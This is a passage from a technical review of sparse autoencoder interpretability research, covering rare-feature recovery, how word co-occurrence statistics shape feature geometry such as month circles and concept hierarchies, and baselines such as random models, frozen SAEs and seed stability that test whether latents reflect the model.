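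They suggest this pattern may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common. If an SAE with N working latents learned the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

For the largest SAE, however, rarity affects the count of alive latents. A latent that activates at random, on average once per 12 million tokens, has about a 43% chance of not activating in a sample of ten million tokens, so some latents for rare concepts may have been counted as dead. This matters less for the smallest SAE, where the threshold is far above the rates at which latents are likely to be missed.

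The more important limitation, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, is that they trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude's pretraining data. A word that is common in one dataset is common in the other, so they could not tell whether a latent depends on how often the concept appeared in the model's training data or in the SAE's.

### Why SAEs miss rare features

There are good reasons to expect an SAE to miss rare features even if the model represents them. One comes directly from the loss. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work it out for a simple case in which every feature has strength 1, all features are at right angles, and each latent serves one feature. If a feature has no latent, the reconstruction error is 1 whenever the feature is present. If it has one, the error disappears and the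 SAE pays only the sparsity penalty, α. For a feature present on a fraction p of tokens, adding the latent therefore reduces the average loss by:

p × (1 − α)

With α = 0.1, a latent for a feature active on one token in 1,000 reduces the loss by 0.0009. A latent for a feature active on one token in 10 million reduces it by 0.00000009, which is 10,000 times less. An SAE with N latents therefore minimises its loss by representing the N most common features.

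Some features may occupy several dimensions, for example by forming a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its loss by dividing such a circle among more and more latents. If the feature is common, an extra latent for it can reduce the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Whether this happens in real models is unknown, and in some of the team's tests on more varied shapes, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early.

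Counting the features an SAE misses requires data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created such data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, in varying strengths. Some features appeared in about 6% of samples and others in as few as three in a million, to imitate the wide range of frequencies in real models. The SAEs had one latent per feature and the correct number of active latents per sample.

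Korznikov and colleagues trained four SAE designs on this data and looked for the latent closest in direction to each true feature. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Yet every design explained 71% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would usually consider a fairly good reconstruction.

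The loss is insensitive to the missing features because feature frequencies vary so widely. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature appearances, and the rarest 57% for only about 1.4%. An SAE could lack all of these rare features with little effect on its average reconstruction.

A shortage of latents cannot be the explanation here, since there was one available for every feature. Slow learning may be part of it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average correction to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature appears. If the directions for two features are equally wrong but one feature is 1,000 times rarer, ordinary gradient descent corrects the rarer feature's direction 1,000 times more slowly. Adam, the optimiser used to train many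 standard SAEs, reduces this imbalance but does not remove it.

Vafaii and colleagues designed a learning rule that compensates for rarity, and tested it on synthetic data with 16,384 features, using the same number of latents. Their method detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any of the SAEs they compared it with. It also changes how the latents respond to overlapping features, so the learning rule may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that some rare features that standard SAEs miss are recoverable from the same data.

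SAEs can miss features for reasons other than rarity. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none, with BatchTopK closely matching just 3. These designs can evidently reconstruct activations well using directions other than the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with partly random components do nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests, which raises a separate doubt about whether latents reflect the model.

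A similar failure occurs with real images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes SAEs trained on a vision model's representations of bird photographs. Few of the birds had purple underparts, and the latents that best matched that attribute retrieved four pictures of birds without purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the SAE having too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

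### Why a missing latent does not show a missing concept

The LRE thresholds and the Claude results suggest that a model may need much less exposure to learn something than an SAE needs to give it a latent. With 12 million alive latents, an SAE has an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 12 million tokens. Over the 2 trillion tokens of OLMo-7B's training, that rate would amount to:

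2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ 167,000 mentions

This is about 167 times the 1,000 co-occurrences at which OLMo-7B usually has a good linear map for a relation.

The two figures are only roughly comparable. They come from different models, and one counts mentions of a single concept while the other counts appearances of two terms together. France and Paris each appear in many passages without the other, so when a pair co-occurs 1,000 times, each term may be mentioned far more often. An LRE also covers a whole relation, so if 100 pairs co-occur 1,000 times each, the model has been trained on 100,000 examples of that relation, which is much closer to 167,000. The cutoffs differ too, since one marks a 50% chance of finding a latent and the other an average causality of 0.9.

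Most importantly, the figure for latents depends on the size of the SAE. Under the same rule, an SAE with a billion alive latents would have an even chance of including a concept mentioned only 2,000 times in 2 trillion tokens. This dependence on size is better evidence than the ratio of 167 because it involves only one model. A concept that appears once in five million tokens would probably have no latent in the two smaller SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet but would probably have one in the largest. All three SAEs were trained on the same model, so the missing latents in the smaller two are not evidence of whether the model represents the concept.

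Templeton and colleagues report that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but their largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They conclude that the model probably has many more features than they found.

A model might also represent a concept by combining features that each have their own latent. Their example is New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. The SAE's code would then contain the information even though no latent is dedicated to the city. Before concluding that a model does not represent a concept that has no latent, researchers should therefore test whether the model can use the concept and whether a classifier can read it from the activations.

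A model can also learn a relation without a good linear map (LRE) for it. OLMo-7B, for example, reaches 84% accuracy on constellations without one.

### Why frequency leaves the origin claim open

An origin claim is about the effect of particular data, which frequency across a whole corpus doesn't measure. The correlation could arise because frequent exposure causes linear maps to form. It could also arise because common things tend to have more familiar names, appear in more varied contexts and receive fuller explanations than rare ones, any of which could help a model form a feature.

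Comparing checkpoints rules out some of these alternative explanations. A relation has the same names and answers at every checkpoint, so those cannot explain why its map improves during training. But as the relation's co-occurrence count rises, the model also learns more of everything else. The most common relations have good maps early, which shows that long training is not necessary, but these relations may also be the easiest to learn for other reasons.

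Even if frequency is a cause, the total number of co-occurrences does not identify which documents mattered. Among 1,000 co-occurrences of "Paris" and "France", a few hundred plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" might account for most of what a model learns about the fact, while hotel listings contribute almost nothing. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) found signs of such differences. They annotated every passage in Wikipedia with the people, places and other entities it mentions, then trained 12 small models on the text. The models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly than when it referred to them indirectly, for example as "the team".

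Their annotations also show that a string count can differ greatly from a model's real exposure. As Gottesman and colleagues retrieved more passages per entity, the precision of string-based searches fell as low as 27%, while their own method's stayed above 97%. A threshold of 1,000 matches may therefore admit concepts with fewer than 1,000 relevant passages.

Latents pose an additional problem because the SAE has its own training data. Researchers could begin to separate its influence by training an SAE on text in which the concept is much rarer or more common than in the model's corpus.

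*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes beyond the evidence when it describes the LRE study as seeking the conditions that "determine" when linear representations arise. A correlation is enough for prediction, and Merullo and colleagues use LRE scores to estimate word frequencies in another model's training data. But they acknowledge that they cannot draw causal conclusions, because pretraining models on altered data would have been too expensive. Such an experiment could test a prediction based on their thresholds. If researchers removed enough documents to reduce a relation's average from 5,000 co-occurrences to 200 and retrained OLMo-7B with everything else unchanged, the relation's causality score should usually fall.

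## How word co-occurrence shapes the arrangement of features

Corpus statistics can also predict how a model arranges a set of related concepts. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived such predictions for months, years and places. The activations for the twelve months, for example, could form a cluster, a line or a circle, in calendar order or not. Because a prediction made from text before anyone examines the model could be wrong in many ways, a match is stronger evidence than a correlation between a count and the presence of a feature.

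### From co-occurrence to word vectors

Karkada and colleagues start with word embeddings, in which a word has the same vector (a list of numbers) in every sentence. Programs such as word2vec learn these vectors only from which words appear near each other, so it is easier to work out how the training text shapes them than how it shapes a language model.

Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all pairs of nearby words that consist of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be word i's overall share. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix compares the two:

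Qᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) ÷ ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is 0 if two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 if they co-occur twice as often, and −2 if they never do. Unlike a raw co-occurrence count, it doesn't rise just because both words are common.

Training adjusts the vectors until the inner product of any two (multiply matching coordinates, then add) is close to the entry for those two words. With far fewer dimensions than words, the vectors cannot match every entry. The best they can do is reproduce the matrix's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern with one number per word that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec comes close to this solution:

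coordinate m of word i = (number for word i in eigenvector m) × √|eigenvalue m|

### Why the months form a circle

A toy example with four seasons shows where the circle comes from. Suppose the entries depend only on how far apart two seasons are:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
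| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.2. A constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue, 2.2, but it does not separate the seasons because it gives them all the same coordinate.

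If the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 are the coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), up to a common scale factor. The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, even though the matrix contains only how often pairs of seasons co-occur.

The same reasoning applies to months if their co-occurrence depends only on the time between them, so that the entry for January and March equals the entry for June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. The eigenvectors are then waves. The first pair, a cosine and a sine, completes one cycle per year and places the months on a circle. The second pair completes two cycles per year, the third pair completes three, and so on.

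How strongly each wave shows up depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls off with time. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the months well. They measure time so that a year has length 2, and the width σ is the time over which the curve falls to about 37% of its height. For many evenly spaced dates, the squared amplitude of the nth wave is:

aₙ² = 2σ ÷ (1 + σ²π²n²)

With an illustrative width of 0.5, or three months, the first two values are:

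a₁² = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.47) ≈ 0.29

a₂² = 1 ÷ (1 + 9.87) ≈ 0.09

The exact formula for twelve points gives 0.30 and 0.10. At this width, the circle accounts for about 56% of the variation among the months, and the second pair of waves accounts for another 19%. In a three-dimensional plot, the second pair bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The theory predicts that years form an open curve with ripples instead of a closed loop, because they don't wrap around from 2020 to 1700.

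### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. Filtering left 3.37 million articles and 2.72 billion tokens, and the vocabulary was the 25,000 most common words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. They estimated the width σ from these statistics, without fitting it to the vectors.

The predicted circle closely matches the one in the Wikipedia word embeddings. "May" is an exception because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when choosing which directions to plot. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their absolute size. The researchers computed the embeddings directly from the matrix instead of running word2vec, so the match tests only the assumption about how months co-occur. The claim that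 training finds the leading eigenvectors rests on the earlier work.

In a more informative comparison, Karkada and colleagues gave Google's language model Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, and recorded the activation at the last token. The months again formed a circle, this time with "May" in its expected position because the prompt made its meaning clear. They present the match as plots without a numerical score, so it is hard to say how close it is. They also found structure that word co-occurrence doesn't predict. Gemma splits years into separate digits, and it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly because they end in the same two digits.

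Other kinds of network produce similar shapes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words present in passages of internet text. The networks formed clusters of related words and circular arrangements, especially when training penalised large weights. They argue that the usual account of superposition, which treats overlap between features as interference to keep low, is incomplete when features are correlated, as they are in real text.

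Because Wikipedia is not Gemma's training corpus, the match can show that Gemma's months are arranged as expected from ordinary English statistics, but not that Wikipedia or any other particular text produced the arrangement. Nearly any large English corpus would probably fit equally well, as with the apostrophe feature.

Irregularities could be more revealing. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about them. A corpus of chemistry papers would presumably produce weaker kinks, or kinks elsewhere. With a fully open model such as Pythia or Olmo 3, researchers could measure co-occurrence in the model's own corpus, use it to predict distortions like these, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than those based on another corpus.

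*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) comes closer to such a test, on a small scale. It derives a transformer's early weights from statistics of the model's training text, such as which token tends to follow which. The model had three layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Even after 30 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights was at least 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Simple statistics may explain more of the weights in a model this small than in a large one.

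### Removing the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from passages that mention two months, in which case removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. This changed 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries and erased all direct information about which months go together. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

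The months still formed a circle in the correct order. The inner products of their vectors even came close to the co-occurrences the team had erased.

This happens because the use of many other words also varies with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Every such word adds entries to the matrix that follow the same yearly wave, so the wave's eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal words. The 144 altered entries are too few to disturb it. The limited number of dimensions also matters, because an embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps mainly the patterns that many words share, whereas one with 25,000 could also reproduce the altered entries.

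Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation with much smaller matrices. The twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, with the month pairs still erased, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The 100 most seasonal words gave a very good reconstruction, better than the same number of random words. The team had picked the seasonal words by comparing their vectors with those of the months, so their success is expected. The failure of the number words is therefore better evidence that seasonality is what matters.

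Karkada and colleagues describe their main test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the co-occurrence matrix, not the text. Deleting the sentences would also weaken the months' links to other words. For example, "The ski season runs from December to March" links the two months to each other and to "ski", and editing the matrix erases only the link between the months. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, and found that embeddings could still complete analogies such as king − queen + woman = man. Neither group retrained a language model, which would be a more direct test.

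The evidence for a feature can therefore come from text that never states the concept. A search for passages about the order of the months would miss ski reports, hurricane warnings and descriptions of beach holidays, though together these may do more than those passages to shape the circle. Tests that remove data are also harder to interpret. If researchers removed every passage that names two months and the circle still formed, they could conclude only that those passages were unnecessary, not that training text was unimportant.

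Concepts probably differ in how much indirect support they get from other words. The linear maps for factual relations (LREs) worked best for pairs that co-occur often, which suggests that direct mentions matter more for these relations. This may be because the use of thousands of words varies with the season, while far fewer words indicate which city is a country's capital.

### Hierarchies of concepts

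Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same approach to categories. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". In Wikipedia, words fewer steps apart in WordNet co-occur more. For words d steps apart, the average entry of the matrix is roughly:

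f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

Each step therefore reduces the entry by about 71%. The consequences are easiest to see in a tree of seven words, where "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Consider the pattern with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the rest. All the other words are equally far from both, so the two contributions to each of them cancel, and the pattern is an eigenvector. Since "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, its eigenvalue is:

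f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 ≈ 1.80

The pattern that separates all the plants from all the animals has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.71, because more words contribute to it. So an embedding with few dimensions will distinguish plants from animals before it distinguishes birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, holds for any regular tree in which co-occurrence depends only on distance and falls as distance grows.

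To test the prediction, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each of 21 starting words. They compared the predicted leading eigenvectors with those of the actual vectors, both in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings (the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token). The match was better than when they shuffled words, whether across the whole vocabulary or within each tree.

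In activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the match was still above both controls but much weaker. This is a significant limitation because SAEs decompose activations. The match may have been weaker partly because Nava and Wyart gave the models single words without context and did not search for the best layer.

### Why a predicted shape says little about use

Word co-occurrence alone can produce an orderly arrangement that looks as though the model developed it for a purpose. Park and colleagues proposed that the step from "animal" to "bird" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal", which would let a model change which animal it represents without changing whether it represents an animal. They found approximately this pattern in Gemma. Nava and Wyart, who revisit that work, also found it in vectors they built from the co-occurrence formula alone, without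 a language model. The right angles may still be useful to the model, but their presence is not evidence that they are.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle but adds them using the same mechanism as for ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert the 14 to February, rather than moving halfway around the circle. The model returns to the circular representation at the end, so the circle may still have some role.

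It is also unclear whether the positions between the points represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early hour shifts a model's representation of a weekday towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour shifts it towards the next. This suggests that the model represents time as a continuous ring, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) describes the question as unresolved. Correctly predicting where the seven weekdays or twelve months lie does not settle it.

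### What co-occurrence leaves out

A language model's vectors, unlike fixed word embeddings, change from layer to layer as attention brings in information from other words. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested whether co-occurrence could stand in for attention. They took the 1,000 most common tokens and predicted each one's average activation at every layer in three ways: with the model's average attention between each pair of tokens, with co-occurrence within five words, and with no context at all. The scores are cosine similarities, averaged over layers:

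| Source of context | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| None | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Co-occurrence provides only about a third of the improvement that average attention does in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma. But all three predictions use the model's own embeddings and other weights, which may already reflect co-occurrence learned in training. The experiment therefore shows that co-occurrence is a poor substitute for attention in a finished model, but it does not measure how much co-occurrence shaped the model during training.

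Simple statistics seem to matter most early in training. In three sizes of Pythia, Adler and colleagues replaced attention for the common tokens with averages that ignore word order. For about the first 100 training steps, this made almost no difference to the models' predictions, even though the models were improving quickly. The harm to predictions then rose sharply, around the time models begin to use patterns from earlier in the same text.

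Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, found a similar change in models trained on transcripts of speech to children. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech, so the model had to learn that a book in the scene makes the spoken word "book" more likely. For 100 nouns, they measured how much more the matching scene token helped predict the spoken word than other scene tokens did, and how well co-occurrence counts explained the differences between nouns.

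In transformers, the counts explained these differences increasingly well at first and then less well, even as the benefit of the matching token kept growing. This could be because the models began to learn something richer than co-occurrence, as Wu and colleagues conclude, or because they learned common pairs first and rarer ones later, which would shrink the differences left to explain.

Two further results support their conclusion. The LSTM, an older type of network, tracked co-occurrence more and more closely but barely learned the task. In a trained transformer, switching off the attention heads that carry information from the scene token to the spoken word raised the average surprisal of the correct word (the negative logarithm of its probability) from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.76. The model therefore needs both training text that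 contains the pairing and a mechanism for using it.

An arrangement can also change while the data stays the same. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on artificial languages in which contexts with different meanings never share a next word. In one, a dark red small circle always leads to the label "red circle", and a red square to a different label. Early in training, the models placed red circles closer to red squares than to blue squares. The labels alone don't explain this, but the inputs share words such as "dark red".

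With enough capacity and training, this arrangement faded, and examples with different labels ended up about equally far apart. The models trained on the same 800 examples up to 10,000 times, far more repetition than is normal in pretraining, so large language models may never reach that stage. But if a predicted arrangement is missing from a finished model, an earlier checkpoint may contain it.

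## Checking that a feature comes from the model and not from the text used to find it

An SAE learns from activations, which depend on both the model and the text researchers run through it, so a latent can reflect either. If the word "papers" appears thousands of times in that text, an SAE can lower its loss by giving the word a latent, whether or not the model has learned anything about papers. The latent would probably get an accurate label, and its activity would agree with a count of the word in the training corpus, even though the model's training had done nothing to create it.

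A latent can also depend on the SAE's random starting values. Researchers have tried to separate these influences by replacing the trained model with a random one, fixing part of the SAE at random values, and changing the SAE's starting values or training text.

### A neuron that changed meaning with the dataset

The problem predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. They ran a large set of sentences through the model, chose a neuron in the final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in a second dataset suggested a different meaning for the neuron, and those in BookCorpus, a collection of books, suggested a third.

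This was typical of the neurons they examined. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, the neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. A researcher with only one of those datasets would have seen a single clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes an easy way to check whether the passages that most activate a neuron come from more than one of the Pile's sources. In that study, every set of top passages came from at least two. The check catches labels that fit only one kind of text, but it can't show that the model learned anything, because a word like "papers" appears in almost every source.

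### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied what SAEs find in a model that has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of RedPajama for each SAE.

| Version | Difference from the trained model |
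|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Step 0 | Has Pythia's own starting weights, from before any training |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Random numbers replace all the weights |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | Random numbers replace all the weights except those that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Control | Keeps the trained weights, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

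In the re-randomised versions, the random numbers have the same mean and variance as the weights they replace.

A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent. It then received passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

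For Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained, step-0 and re-randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models and got similar results.

The control's low score shows that the test measures something. A latent scores well only if a token produces similar activations each time it appears. Random models meet that condition because they still convert each token to the same vector every time.

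The label for one latent from the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B is misleading. The latent responds to "papers", and its description mentions academic papers, court documents, writing, research and education. But the passages that activate it most are about abrasive papers, proofreading for students and the documents needed to drive a vehicle. At step 0 the model has not been trained on any text, so the references to research and education must come from the passages and from what the labelling model learned in its own training.

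Evidence about how a model uses a latent, such as the effect of removing Pythia's apostrophe latent, is harder to reproduce in an untrained model, where the words that a latent promotes would be arbitrary.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens a latent responds to. They took the passages that activate it most and calculated each token's share, pₜ, of the latent's total activation. The entropy of these shares is:

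H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. A latent with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has an entropy of about 0.47. A latent with its activation spread evenly over eight words for family members has an entropy of 3.

In trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy therefore distinguished trained models from random ones, which the interpretability scores had not done.

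High entropy together with an accurate description is better evidence of learning than either alone. The control had the highest entropy of all, but its latents responded to many tokens with nothing in common, and their descriptions predicted little. In random models, latents that responded to more tokens had worse descriptions. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

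A low entropy is less informative, since the apostrophe latent would score low even though the removal experiment showed that Pythia uses it. Heap and colleagues describe entropy as only an indirect measure of abstractness, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Why a random network can look interpretable

Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for, and that random networks preserve it. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, so x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives:

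Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not z, so an SAE that could find the sparse code before the multiplication may also find it afterwards, even if W is random.

Random networks may also add sparsity of their own. In a test on artificial data, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct structured inputs than unstructured random inputs. The difference was much smaller after both kinds of data had passed through a small random network. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect explains the Pythia results.

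Earlier work on models trained on chess games fits the first explanation, because SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a word often corresponds to a concept and most words are rare, but a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the input. If random networks mainly pass on structure from the input, SAEs should find more meaningful structure in them when the input is language than when it is chess.

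### SAEs with frozen random parts

A different baseline keeps the trained model and makes the SAE partly random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions. One has a frozen decoder, so its latents keep their random starting directions. Another has a frozen encoder, so chance determines which inputs each latent responds to most. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move at most about 37 degrees from their random starting points (a cosine similarity of 0.8).

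The best restricted versions came close to ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing (predicting a concept from a single latent) and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (changing one fact about a subject without changing others). But these figures come from different baselines. For one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma, the averages over three seeds were:

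| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder does fairly well at probing but much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all layers and models, full training scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

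Some of the remaining ties may be due to noisy tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same probing test five times on one unchanged SAE. From the variation between runs, Chanin calculated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004 and would be better for comparing SAEs with frozen baselines.

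The soft-frozen result is still hard to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a concept whose direction is unrelated to the starting directions has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any latent, yet these SAEs edit facts as well as ordinary ones do. The editing test involves learning which latents to change, so several latents that each match a concept poorly may together have the same effect as one that matches it well. A good editing score is therefore weak evidence that any single latent matches a feature of the model.

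These baselines test the SAE rather than the model, because an SAE could beat all of them by learning the statistics of its text very well, even on an untrained model.

### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE recovers features that exist in the model, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing the latents of two such SAEs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

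Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Two smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, trained on 8 billion tokens of Pythia's own corpus, shared 42%. Both Pythia SAEs used the same model and the same text in the same order, so the disagreement must come from the SAE's training. Even among nine SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight.

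Many unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Depending on which SAE they had, researchers might treat this feature as one of the model's basic concepts or conclude that the model doesn't have it.

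### Replies about seed stability

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unmatched latents matter less than their number suggests. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents reappeared in almost all of them, while a smaller group appeared in almost none.

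Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned parts of words more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable ones).

As a group, the unstable latents cover nearly the same region of activation space with every seed, so they are not pure noise. The individual latents differ between seeds much as positions on the same map can be described with north and east or with northeast and southeast. If this is right, researchers should not match a single unstable latent to a concept in the corpus, though they could still study the region as a whole.

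*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models. This is an average similarity, not a share of latents, so it can't be compared directly with the 30% figure. If 30% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.65, the average would be about 0.76, although only 30% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

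Studies disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK much more consistent than the standard ReLU design on artificial data, which they explain with a proof that applies under ideal conditions. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable on real activations.

Better training may reduce the problem. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the encoder and decoder directions of each latent to have an inner product of exactly 1. On Gemma 2 2B, this made SAEs more similar across seeds and nearly eliminated latents that never activate.

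Training on more activations also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the latents closely matched those of the large-sample SAE after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already good at 5 million, so it's a poor guide to whether the latents have settled.

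If a feature appears in SAEs trained with different seeds, it isn't an accident of the SAE's initialization, but this doesn't show that the model learned it. SAEs trained on a model with random weights might also have a latent for "papers" with every seed.

### Dense latents

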